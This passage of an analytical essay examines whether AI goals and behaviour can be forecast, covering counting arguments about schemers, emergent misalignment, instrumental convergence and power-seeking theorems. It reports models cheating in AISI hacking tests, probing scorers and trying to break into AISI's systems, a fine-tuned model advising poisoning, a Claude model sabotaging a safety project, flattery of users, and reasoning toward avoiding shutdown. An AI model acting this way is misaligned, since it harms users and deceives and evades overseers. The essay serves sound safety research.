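More training examples help only if some of them distinguish the goal the developers want from the other goals that fit. A few mazes with blue doors would show what Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent steers toward, but a million more with red doors would not. The video-game agents that ran past the coin are a real example. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to fix the problem. But the developers had to know which feature to vary, and in this case they could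 see both the coin and the end of the level.

### Counting the goals that fit

Many arguments that training will produce the wrong goal share a general form, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes: there are many more Xs than Ys in the space we are drawing from, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Here the Ys are the goals that developers want.

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument that training data alone does not determine the goal a machine learns. He was answering Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training a machine to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness its goal. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and other things. Any set of photographs that people could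 label would fit an enormous number of these sorting rules, including some that count a microscopic model of a smiling face as a smile. Which rule the machine learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies counting to *schemers*, models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still score highly, because any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until training ends, whereas other models need a fairly specific goal. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore score highly, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He finds a "hazy" version more convincing, in which he argues only that there seem to be many ways to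 end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. Suppose someone trains a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers and gives it 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. Nearly all the functions that get the 992 examples right give arbitrary answers to everything else, and a typical one would get only about 5,000 of the remaining pairs right. The counting argument therefore implies that the network will memorise its examples and learn nothing about addition, but such networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

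Networks can merely memorise their training data. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. Ordinary training passes by a great many bad networks without settling on one, so counting them is little help in predicting where training will end up.

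Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, a weakness shared by some of Yudkowsky's antipredictions. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith's estimate is about 25 per cent, for a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and was trained with roughly the standard methods of 2023. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same claim, but they differ enough to test. One such model turning out to be a schemer would favour Carlsmith's forecast by about 8 bits, while one that wasn't a schemer would favour Belrose and Pope's by about 0.4 bits, so it would take many non-scheming models for the evidence to clearly support theirs.

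Steven Byrnes, replying to the essay, argued that a sensible counting argument gives more weight to simpler possibilities instead of treating them all as equally likely, and that it then correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. He thinks it still predicts trouble with goals, because many different goals would each lead a capable schemer to give the right answers in training. Another reader asked what the counting adds once we weight the possibilities by simplicity. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6.

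The chance that training produces the intended goal depends on how many unintended goals also score perfectly and how strongly training favours each one. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training produces it. If the intended goal takes 20 bits to describe and the unintended goals that also score perfectly take 30 bits each, each unintended goal is about a thousandth as likely as the intended one. With ten unintended goals, there is about a 1 per cent chance that training produces one of them. With a thousand, the chances are roughly even, and with a million, the odds are about a thousand to one against the intended goal. Counting the goals is therefore useful only alongside a measure of what training favours, and nobody has such a measure for goals.

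The parody also doesn't address part of the problem. *Magical Categories* retells a story, which Yudkowsky says may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 100 photographs, half of them with tanks, and it then classified 100 new ones perfectly. It failed when the army tried it, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. The network had learned a simple rule rather than memorising the photographs, and the rule worked on new photographs from the same collection, but it was the wrong rule. The success of neural networks on new data refutes the idea that training picks at random from everything that fits, but we can't use it to predict which of two simple rules a network will learn when both fit.

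The hazy argument holds up better than the strict one. Twenty years ago it was reasonable to worry that large networks would memorise their data, and experiments later showed that the worry was mostly wrong. A hazy argument can justify taking a possibility seriously until someone has done the experiments, but it can't justify a high probability if the results count against that possibility.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained system has a precise goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how natural selection could produce a frog that aims at flies rather than at small black dots, when nearly all the dots around it are flies. Belrose and Pope answer that selection only had to produce frogs that behaved well in situations they were likely to meet, and that the same is true of training an AI system. This is right while the situations stay the same. If somebody flicks black pellets past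 the frog, what it snaps at will matter a great deal, whether or not we call that its goal.

### Gaming the score

These arguments would carry more weight if people had used them to predict what trained systems went on to do. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, criticises the two for offering an analogy with evolution but no theory that data could refute. The criticism has some force, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's good behaviour in ordinary use reveals little about what it would pursue as a superintelligence, yet they count its bad behaviour as the kind of thing they expected. To judge the forecasts fairly, we have to look for ones made in advance that could have failed.

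One of these forecasts concerned systems that pursue a high score in ways their developers did not intend. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a machine trained to produce smiles would seem to work correctly while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it would manufacture them. Nobody can test the second half of that forecast yet, but a milder version has come true. Chatbots trained on users' approval have learned to flatter them, sometimes to the point of encouraging users who were losing touch with reality.

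Systems also look for shortcuts when they are taking tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its hacking tests. In these tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system while following rules about what it may attack. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to break the rules, although nobody had prompted it to. Some searched the internet for the solution, some attacked machines that were not part of the task, and some probed the scoring software to see whether it would leak the answer. One test was impossible because of a setup mistake. The model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

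AISI used another AI model to look for cheating. It may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. Asking the models was not a reliable check. They did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. AISI does not claim that the models meant to deceive anyone.

The forecast that systems would exploit gaps between the score and the task has therefore been largely accurate. It was a fairly safe forecast, since carmakers exploit such gaps in fuel standards and Thompson's circuit exploited one without any intelligence. AISI found that the models differed widely in how they cheated, and that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI says this is because the details of a model's training, including its training in good behaviour, have a large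 effect. Someone who knew only that a model had learned by pursuing scores could have predicted that it would sometimes cheat, but not how often, or whether its successor would be worse.

### A result that surprised researchers

Early in 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a result that hardly anyone seems to have predicted. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes their experiment. They gave GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, a little extra training (*fine-tuning*) on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

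As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, it gave 15. It gave 40 for how well its values matched human ones, which led them to investigate further. Asked for its philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. Asked what to do about an annoying husband, it recommended muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues called this spread from narrow training in one bad behaviour to many other kinds of bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

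The model did not behave like this all the time. It gave clearly malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes how the team changed the training data to find the cause:

| Extra training given to GPT-4o | Effect on unrelated questions |
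|---|---|
| None | Almost no malicious answers |
| Insecure code, with the flaws not mentioned | Malicious answers to some questions |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | No misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example for a security class | Most of the misalignment disappears |

The last row suggests that the flaws had this effect only because the assistant was slipping them to someone who had not asked for them. Evans suggests that an assistant which betrays people when writing code but is otherwise kind and honest would be unlike any character in the text the model first learned from. A generally malicious assistant is more familiar, so training may reach it more easily. He stresses that this is not a full explanation.

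Before publishing, the team described the experiment to researchers who did not know the outcome and asked what they expected. Evans says they did not expect the actual outcome, and he knows of no earlier theory that predicted it. When the results came out, some people said they had expected them. *On emergent misalignment* quotes one who thought it fairly straightforward that a model trained to undermine people's interests in one area would do so in others. Evans pointed to the survey in response. It was small, but it is better evidence than the argument over ice cream, because the team asked for predictions before anyone could adjust them to fit the result.

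The finding gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support. Someone who knew only what the fine-tuning rewarded could have predicted insecure code, but would have had no reason to expect advice about antifreeze. The kind of behaviour that emerged fits their view less well. They expect AI systems to steer toward "something weird" that would seem pointless and alien to us, but this model acquired a recognisably human sort of wickedness. Its bad habits spread to other behaviour that people would also call wicked, and one would hope that good habits might spread in the same way.

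Later work showed that the effect also occurs without an artificial set of examples. Evans describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a Claude model practised coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviour unrelated to code, and it tried to sabotage a real safety project that researchers let it work on. Anthropic had also trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure their capabilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that nobody had intended.

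The effect is also less regular than the early reports suggested. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed none of it unless the researchers asked for code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt in which only two of twelve openly available models consistently became misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of that cure came from a difference in the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. A forecaster who considers the content of the training examples but overlooks their length may therefore make wrong predictions.

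### Forecasting misalignment before training

A surprising result may become predictable once people have studied it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this has already happened. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they recorded the models' internal activity on the training examples and 822 other prompts, and calculated how far each prompt lay from the average training example in the model's representations. They then fine-tuned the models and had another AI score the answers for evil from 0 to 100.

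Prompts closer to the training examples drew more evil answers. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers always became less evil as distance increased. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that worked best, although many other layers showed the same pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could help predict its scores afterwards.

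Li and colleagues also changed the form of some of the training data but kept its content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code. The rate of misalignment fell by about half on average. The form of the examples, which a developer might not think of as part of what they were rewarding, strongly affected what the model learned.

A developer can use distance to predict which prompts are likely to draw the worst answers from a model that becomes misaligned, but deciding whether to use some training data requires predicting whether the model will become misaligned at all. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested such predictions with more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each question asked whether training a particular model on particular data would clearly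 increase one kind of bad behaviour. They held back the five most capable models and some of the data for the final test.

Each forecaster's score was the chance that it gave a higher probability to a case in which the behaviour increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models, given a description of the problem and 100 of the training examples, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that tried to forecast the effect of training on themselves scored 0.45. The best method scored 0.80. It used an AI model to read the training data and judge how strongly and broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour. It then combined those judgements with the existing tendencies of the model being trained and a record of how often each behaviour had increased in earlier experiments.

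A score of 0.80 is much better than guessing but far from certain. The behaviour increased in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so a forecaster who always said 22 per cent would have an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the best method. When Chen and colleagues used this method to remove suspect examples from a real training dataset, the models they trained usually did better on multiple-choice questions about how to behave, but the benefit was unclear in long simulated conversations.

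These results support the reader who thought the observer could have predicted ice cream with more effort. By September 2026, people could partly forecast what they could not foresee in early 2025. But the improvement came from training many models and using the record of how they turned out to judge new cases, not from reasoning about the training objective alone. That record covers only small sets of 1,000 examples and one training method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can behave badly in quite different ways, so a developer with a correct forecast of the rate may still not know what to guard against. Chen and colleagues also named the bad behaviour in advance in every question they asked, and they leave predicting failures that nobody has thought to list for future work.

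## Predicting an agent's means without knowing its ends

Even if nobody can tell which goals training will give a system, we may be able to predict some of what it will do. We can be fairly sure that a stranger will pick up a banknote she finds on the pavement, even if we don't know what she will spend it on, because money helps with so many things. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents would find the same means useful for many different goals.

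### The alien machine

Suppose an explorer lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables that carry large currents. She has no idea what it is for, but she is sure somebody built it. In *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks how anyone could justify the same conclusion about a similar machine, full of cables and meshing gears. If we don't know what a machine is meant to do, we seem to have no criterion for calling it a better design than a clump of dirt.

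He answers that the parts solve problems that arise in pursuing many different ends. Builders who want to do the same thing tomorrow as today need parts that keep their shape, as metal does. If it is more efficient to generate power in one place and use it in another, they also need a way to move it. Cables transmit current and gears transmit force, whereas most random shapes turning against each other would jam or fly apart. The explorer can therefore judge how well a cable carries current, even though she can't judge the whole machine.

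Yudkowsky accepts that the explorer has to assume the builders' goals have some regularity over time. If their goals changed at random from one moment to the next, a pipe would be no more useful to them than a rainstorm, because no lasting object would help them.

One reader objected that a bomb is designed to fly apart, so anyone who judges gears well designed because they stay together has already guessed at their purpose. That is true, but the guess is much weaker than a guess about what the machine produces. Another reader pointed out that natural selection has also made gears and electrical conductors, so such parts are evidence of an optimisation process, but not necessarily of a mind.

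A third reader would have recognised the machine by elimination, because no natural process could have made it. Elimination works for simple objects too, such as a salt crystal with twelve faces, since salt naturally forms cubes. But the explorer learns from it only that somebody has been there. If she reasons from shared means, she can also predict that the next alien settlement she finds will have an efficient way to move energy, whatever the aliens do there.

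### Omohundro and Bostrom

In 2008 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made a similar argument about AI systems. One of his examples was a superintelligent chess computer whose programmers gave it no aim except to play chess well. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The computer does whatever it expects will make it play better chess.
2. It would play no chess if somebody switched it off, and worse chess if somebody gave it a different goal.
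3. It would play better with improved software and more computing power, which requires materials and energy.
4. A capable enough computer would work all this out.
5. It will therefore try to protect itself and its goal, improve itself and acquire resources, although nobody programmed it to do any of these things.

Hardly any of this depends on chess, so Omohundro expected the same "drives" in AI systems of almost any design.

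The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012. He combined it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. If that is right, knowing that an agent is intelligent does not help us guess what it wants. His argument about means has this structure:

1. Survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources would each make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
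2. Intelligent agents tend to pursue what would help them achieve their final goals.
3. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these things, whatever their final goals are.

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the conclusion, which is about what an agent will do, does not follow from the first premise, which is about what would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026) makes the same distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help Thorstad too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

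In these cases the second premise fails because the drawbacks of pursuing something useful can outweigh the benefits. To predict what an agent will pursue, we need to look at the choices it faces.

### Four end states

Suppose an agent has to go left or right. Going left leads to state A, while going right lets it choose between states B, C and D. We don't know how much it values any of them, so we draw the four values independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties negligible. Each state is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and three of the four are on the right. An agent that knows its own values and acts on them therefore has a three in four chance of going right.

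We have predicted the agent's first move with 75 per cent confidence while knowing nothing about what it wants. We still can't say where it will end up, since each end state has a 25 per cent chance. With n end states on the right instead of three, the chance of going right is n/(n + 1), so with 99 end states it is 99 per cent.

Using the scores from earlier in the report, a 75 per cent forecast that the agent will go right scores about 0.6 bits more than even odds if it does and 1 bit less if it goes left, for an average gain of 0.19 bits. With 99 states on the right, the average gain is 0.92 bits. It can never exceed 1 bit, which is also the limit for Meehl's predictions of direction.

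Gallow describes a game with the same structure. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and the agent's desires are random, the first prize is its favourite only one time in five. It will therefore usually wait, even though the first prize has an even chance of beating any particular later one.

These examples depend on the agent being able to choose later. If a die picked between B, C and D instead, the agent would compare A with the average of the other three and go right only half the time.

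### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this reasoning to a much larger class of problems, called *Markov decision processes*. Such a process has finitely many states and actions, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. The agent adds up the rewards of the states it passes through, and later rewards may count for less. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward.

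Suppose that going right gives the agent a copy of every possible future it would have on the left, with some states swapped for others, and perhaps extra futures as well. Suppose also that the agent can reach these states only by going left or right now. A goal can be rearranged by assigning the same rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any goal, at least as many of its rearrangements make going right optimal as make going left optimal.

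The four-state example shows why. If the rewards are 10 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D, the agent should go left. If we swap the rewards for A and B, it should go right. The same swap pairs each goal that favours left with a different goal that favours right, so goals that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right. The four rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, of which 6 put the largest reward at A and 18 put it on the right.

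The theorem holds for the rearrangements of any goal, so it does not assume that anyone picks the agent's goal at random. "Most goals" means most of these rearrangements, counted equally. To turn the count into a probability, we have to assume that each rearrangement is equally likely. Turner and colleagues point out that some may be more likely than others in practice.

Turner and colleagues also proved that agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend not to end up in any one particular state if there are others they could stay in instead. In many models, being shut down is a single state that the agent can never leave, so they conclude that optimal agents will tend to avoid it. They illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that keeps the maze and the ghosts but replaces the usual score with arbitrary rewards. If a ghost will catch the player on the left, going left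 leads straight to one "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most rearrangements of the rewards, although few of them resemble the real score.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of possible goals. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 in state A and 3/4, the average of the best of three values, at the junction on the right.

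More power does not always make a move more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a counterexample in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal only one time in three. The same figures apply to an invented road map in which one road leads to a hub from which a traveller can reach any of three towns, and the other is a short cut to two of them. The hub gives her more power, but if each town is equally likely to be her favourite, the short cut is the better road two times out of three.

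### Changing the assumptions

The forecast in the four-state example weakens when we change its assumptions one at a time. In the rows about costs, failure and caring about the move itself, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Change to the example | Chance that the agent goes right |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| A is three times as likely as each other state to be the favourite | 50% |
| B, C and D are always equally good | 50% |
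| The agent finds its best move 60% of the time and otherwise flips a coin | 65% |
| Training makes A the favourite 90% of the time and otherwise changes nothing | 7.5% |
| Going right costs 0.25 | 50% |
| Going right fails a third of the time, leaving the agent with 0 | 50% |
| The agent also cares about the move itself, as much as about where it ends up | 67.5% |

*Goals that favour one state.* If many agents want A, the number of alternatives may not matter. A forecaster who expects A to be popular needs to weigh that against the three states on the right.

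The result of counting states also depends on how we divide them up, as did the even spread behind Yudkowsky's antipredictions. Thorstad shows this with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states in which an agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave. Suppose designers offer an agent Dreamland in place of a single shutdown state. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there. If agents would go, designers could easily make them harmless. But if agents would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do, and we can't predict that they will avoid shutdown just because it is one state among many.

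Most agents would probably care little about the difference between one way of counting sheep and another. In the four-state example, dividing A into ten versions that the agent values independently would cut the chance of going right to 3 in 13, or 23 per cent, but the chance would not change if the agent valued all ten equally. A forecaster therefore has to know which differences the agent cares about, which means knowing something about its goals. But the argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown does not depend entirely on counting outcomes. Shutting an agent down stops it from fetching milk, proving theorems or making paperclips, and a great many goals would distinguish between those activities.

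The theorem covers only optimal policies in environments the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but they expect their main conclusions to apply to such systems too. An agent that cares only about the next state gains nothing from having a choice later, so it is as likely to go left as right.

An agent does not have to be optimal to be likely to go right. One that chose the worst of the four states would also go right three times in four, as would one that picked a state at random, because all three agents choose among the end states without favouring A. Going right, like a surprising move by Deep Blue or RandomBlue, is therefore no evidence that an agent is good at getting what it wants.

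*Goals shaped by training.* Training does not pick at random among the ways of rearranging an agent's values across its options. Thorstad gives the example of a man who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a man who would rather rob her, but it does not follow that the first man could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

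This is a good reply to anyone who treats the count as a probability. It does not establish which goals training will produce, and Thorstad is too confident, given the evidence, that a superintelligent system would learn the right ones. As support, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. Training could also strengthen the original forecast, for instance by rewarding a system on long tasks in which gaining options usually helps.

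*Large losses from gaining options.* Having three states to choose from is worth, on average, 0.25 more than having one, so losing 0.25 to gain those options removes the advantage. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Collecting resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would find such costs much lower than we do. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that its costs are low means assuming something about its desires. This is only partly right. Greater skill reduces the chance of failure whatever the agent wants, and in the table a one in three chance of failure is enough to bring the forecast down to even odds. But an agent that dislikes harming people may dislike it just as much however skilled it becomes.

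An agent may also care about the means themselves. Someone who wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to stop, even to obtain a faster computer. If we know nothing about such preferences, they are as likely to favour one action as another, so they weaken the forecast but don't reverse it.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow investigated how far instrumental rationality alone would push an agent toward the means on Bostrom's list. He supposed that an agent's desires are random, so that we expect it to value every possible world equally and can't infer how much it values one world from how much it values another. If such an agent faces a single choice between two actions, with no later choices, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring it a fortune, because it may have no use for the money.

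Gallow found three biases when there are more than two actions or when there are later choices. One is toward actions that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes, so it is less likely to be very high or very low than the value of a certain outcome, and therefore less likely to be the best of three or more options. Gallow doubts that this bias favours better technology or a better mind, since their effects are hard to foresee.

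The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it will soon choose between two prizes, and can first change its desires so that it is certain to pick prize a. Changing them leaves one possible outcome, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two. If the values of these three outcomes are independent, it will keep its desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. Both claims could be true, because agents can tend to do something that rationality doesn't require.

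The third bias is toward actions that allow more choices later, as in the game with a prize each day. Gallow warns against confusing this with a bias toward survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it chooses again. An agent that picks a complete plan at the start will probably play roulette, because only one of its many possible plans takes the safe option straight away.

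He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and adds that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Gallow's conclusion about resources seems too sweeping for many practical decisions. People usually want money because it lets them decide later how to use it. Where that is true and money is easy to get, the bias he describes toward having more choices later is also a bias toward getting money. He allows that gaining resources and keeping more choices for later may overlap in particular decisions.

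### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis that Gallow criticises. He compares situations by the gambles, or sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes, that an agent could bring about in them. He makes only weak assumptions about the agent's goals: no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values, no pattern of values is impossible, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

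If one situation offers every gamble that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead. So does free information, which an agent can always ignore. If the situation also lets the agent improve on every gamble available in the other, whatever its goals, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power come close to meeting this stronger condition, though only with a good deal of idealisation.

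Gallow complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful in the same sense as free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also show when agents will run risks to get power. An agent that can improve on every available gamble by gaining power will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to gain it.

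Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what agents with random goals will choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four, the agent chooses between these situations:

| | Rule out one outcome; the other three are equally likely | Raise one outcome to 1/2; the other three have 1/6 each |
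|---|---|---|
| Agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest | Satisfied for certain | Satisfied 5 times in 6 |
| Agent that wants one outcome and no other | Satisfied 1 time in 3 | Satisfied 1 time in 2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first situation, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of agent is more common, even if we don't know which outcomes they like or hate.

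This difficulty disappears if one situation gives the agent complete control, because the agent could then bring about any outcome it likes, and no agent can do better than that. Tarsney therefore thinks the forecast is more useful when agents have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power than in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that and seeking power may mean giving up a quiet life.

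One agent's power doesn't always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends who all want the same pizza toppings, but are so deferential that any of them could change the order by asking, so each has complete power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power does limit another's. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet have a formal account of when power-seeking agents will disempower others.

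### How strong a forecast survives

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, assessed Omohundro's argument as a forecast. They separated the claim that AI systems could develop the drives he described from the stronger claim that AI systems very likely would. They considered the weaker claim almost certainly true, since each step in the chess computer's behaviour follows from its goal, but the stronger claim needs further assumptions.

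They used people as a test case. Many people turn down powerful careers, and few work hard at becoming more rational. If an AI system could have any motivation that a person can have, some systems should be equally unambitious. Omohundro's defenders must therefore assume either that AI systems will have different motives from these people, or that these people would become ambitious if they became superintelligent. They must also assume the drives would be strong enough to override everything else. Armstrong and colleagues think this is more plausible for systems with simple goals. Thorstad has several reasons not to rob a bank, but the chess computer's only goal is chess, so it has no reason to hold back.

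Armstrong and colleagues still think Omohundro's account is useful as a simplified model, much as supply and demand curves are useful although real buyers and sellers don't behave exactly as the curves describe. A designer who thinks a system will not seek resources can explain which of the model's assumptions the system breaks.

If an agent plans ahead, cares about what happens later and can gain options while giving up little else that it values, it will probably take them. Suppose a software agent has a week-long task and its operator offers it free storage for backups. A forecaster who doesn't know the task can still reasonably predict that the agent will accept. The storage would be just as useful if the agent had to break into another company's computers to get it. But to predict whether it would do that, the forecaster has to know how much weight the agent gives to following rules,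 how likely the break-in is to succeed and how much the storage would improve the agent's results.

A prediction about an agent's means fails when those means stop serving its ends. A chess engine rarely gives up its queen for nothing, so an observer might expect it always to protect its queen, but it will sacrifice the queen if that wins the game.

The forecast also doesn't cover how much of something an agent will pursue. Thorstad observes that most people want some money, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. So evidence that an agent will accept free storage is not evidence that it would take every computer it could reach.

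## What kind of prediction arguments about AI safety need

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse this winter. That is reason enough to close it, even if she has no idea which cable will snap or when. An engineer who wants to reopen the bridge has to show that a collapse is very unlikely under any load it may have to carry. The repair crew need to know which cable is weak and how long it will last.

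People use predictions about AI in the same three ways. A *warning* needs a high enough probability that the result will fall in some bad class of outcomes. An *assurance* needs grounds for believing that no likely result will fall in any such class. *Preparation* needs a prediction of part of the path to the result, such as which dangerous abilities will appear, when they will appear and what signs will come before them.

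The higher the stakes, the lower the probability needed to justify a warning. If closing the bridge costs £1 million and prevents a collapse that would cost £1 billion, closing it is worthwhile whenever the chance of collapse is above one in a thousand. Some well-known estimates for AI are far higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s introduction to the subject, *The Problem*, puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has called 10 per cent within 20 years a reasonable number and has said elsewhere that he thinks the risk is above 50 per cent. Any of these figures would justify very expensive precautions, if they worked, and none is compatible with an assurance of safety. MIRI's warning would therefore still stand if a critic showed that the chance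 was 10 per cent rather than 90.

### The argument for catastrophe in four premises

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs four things to be true:

1. Someone builds an AI system that is far better than people at reaching its goals.
2. The goal it acquires in training is not one we would choose.
3. Most such goals are best served by outcomes without us.
4. The system succeeds.

These are different kinds of forecast:

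| Premise | What it forecasts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds it | The direction of an industry | Who, when and by what method |
| Its goal is not one we would choose | The direction of training, whose result falls outside a small class | Which goal it acquires |
| Most such goals are best served without us | Which outcomes would rank highest on criteria nobody knows | What the system would do with the world |
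| It succeeds | That a very capable agent reaches its target | Its moves |

Only the last row resembles the forecast that Stockfish will beat an amateur.

The grounds differ too. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares expect someone to build such a system because companies are trying to and would profit from it, because AI can speed up AI research, and because no law of physics prevents it. MIRI adds that computers seldom stop at human level. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and far surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI also argues that any system able to finish long, difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently, since it has to keep finding ways round obstacles.

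MIRI supports the premise about outcomes without us by arguing that people can get in the way. If a system's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who tries to switch it off is an obstacle, just as a wall is. Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise that the system succeeds by arguing that machines could think fast and copy themselves easily. They compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

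Here are three invented sets of probabilities. Each figure assumes that the premises above it are true.

| | Confident | Uncertain | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds it | 98% | 90% | 90% |
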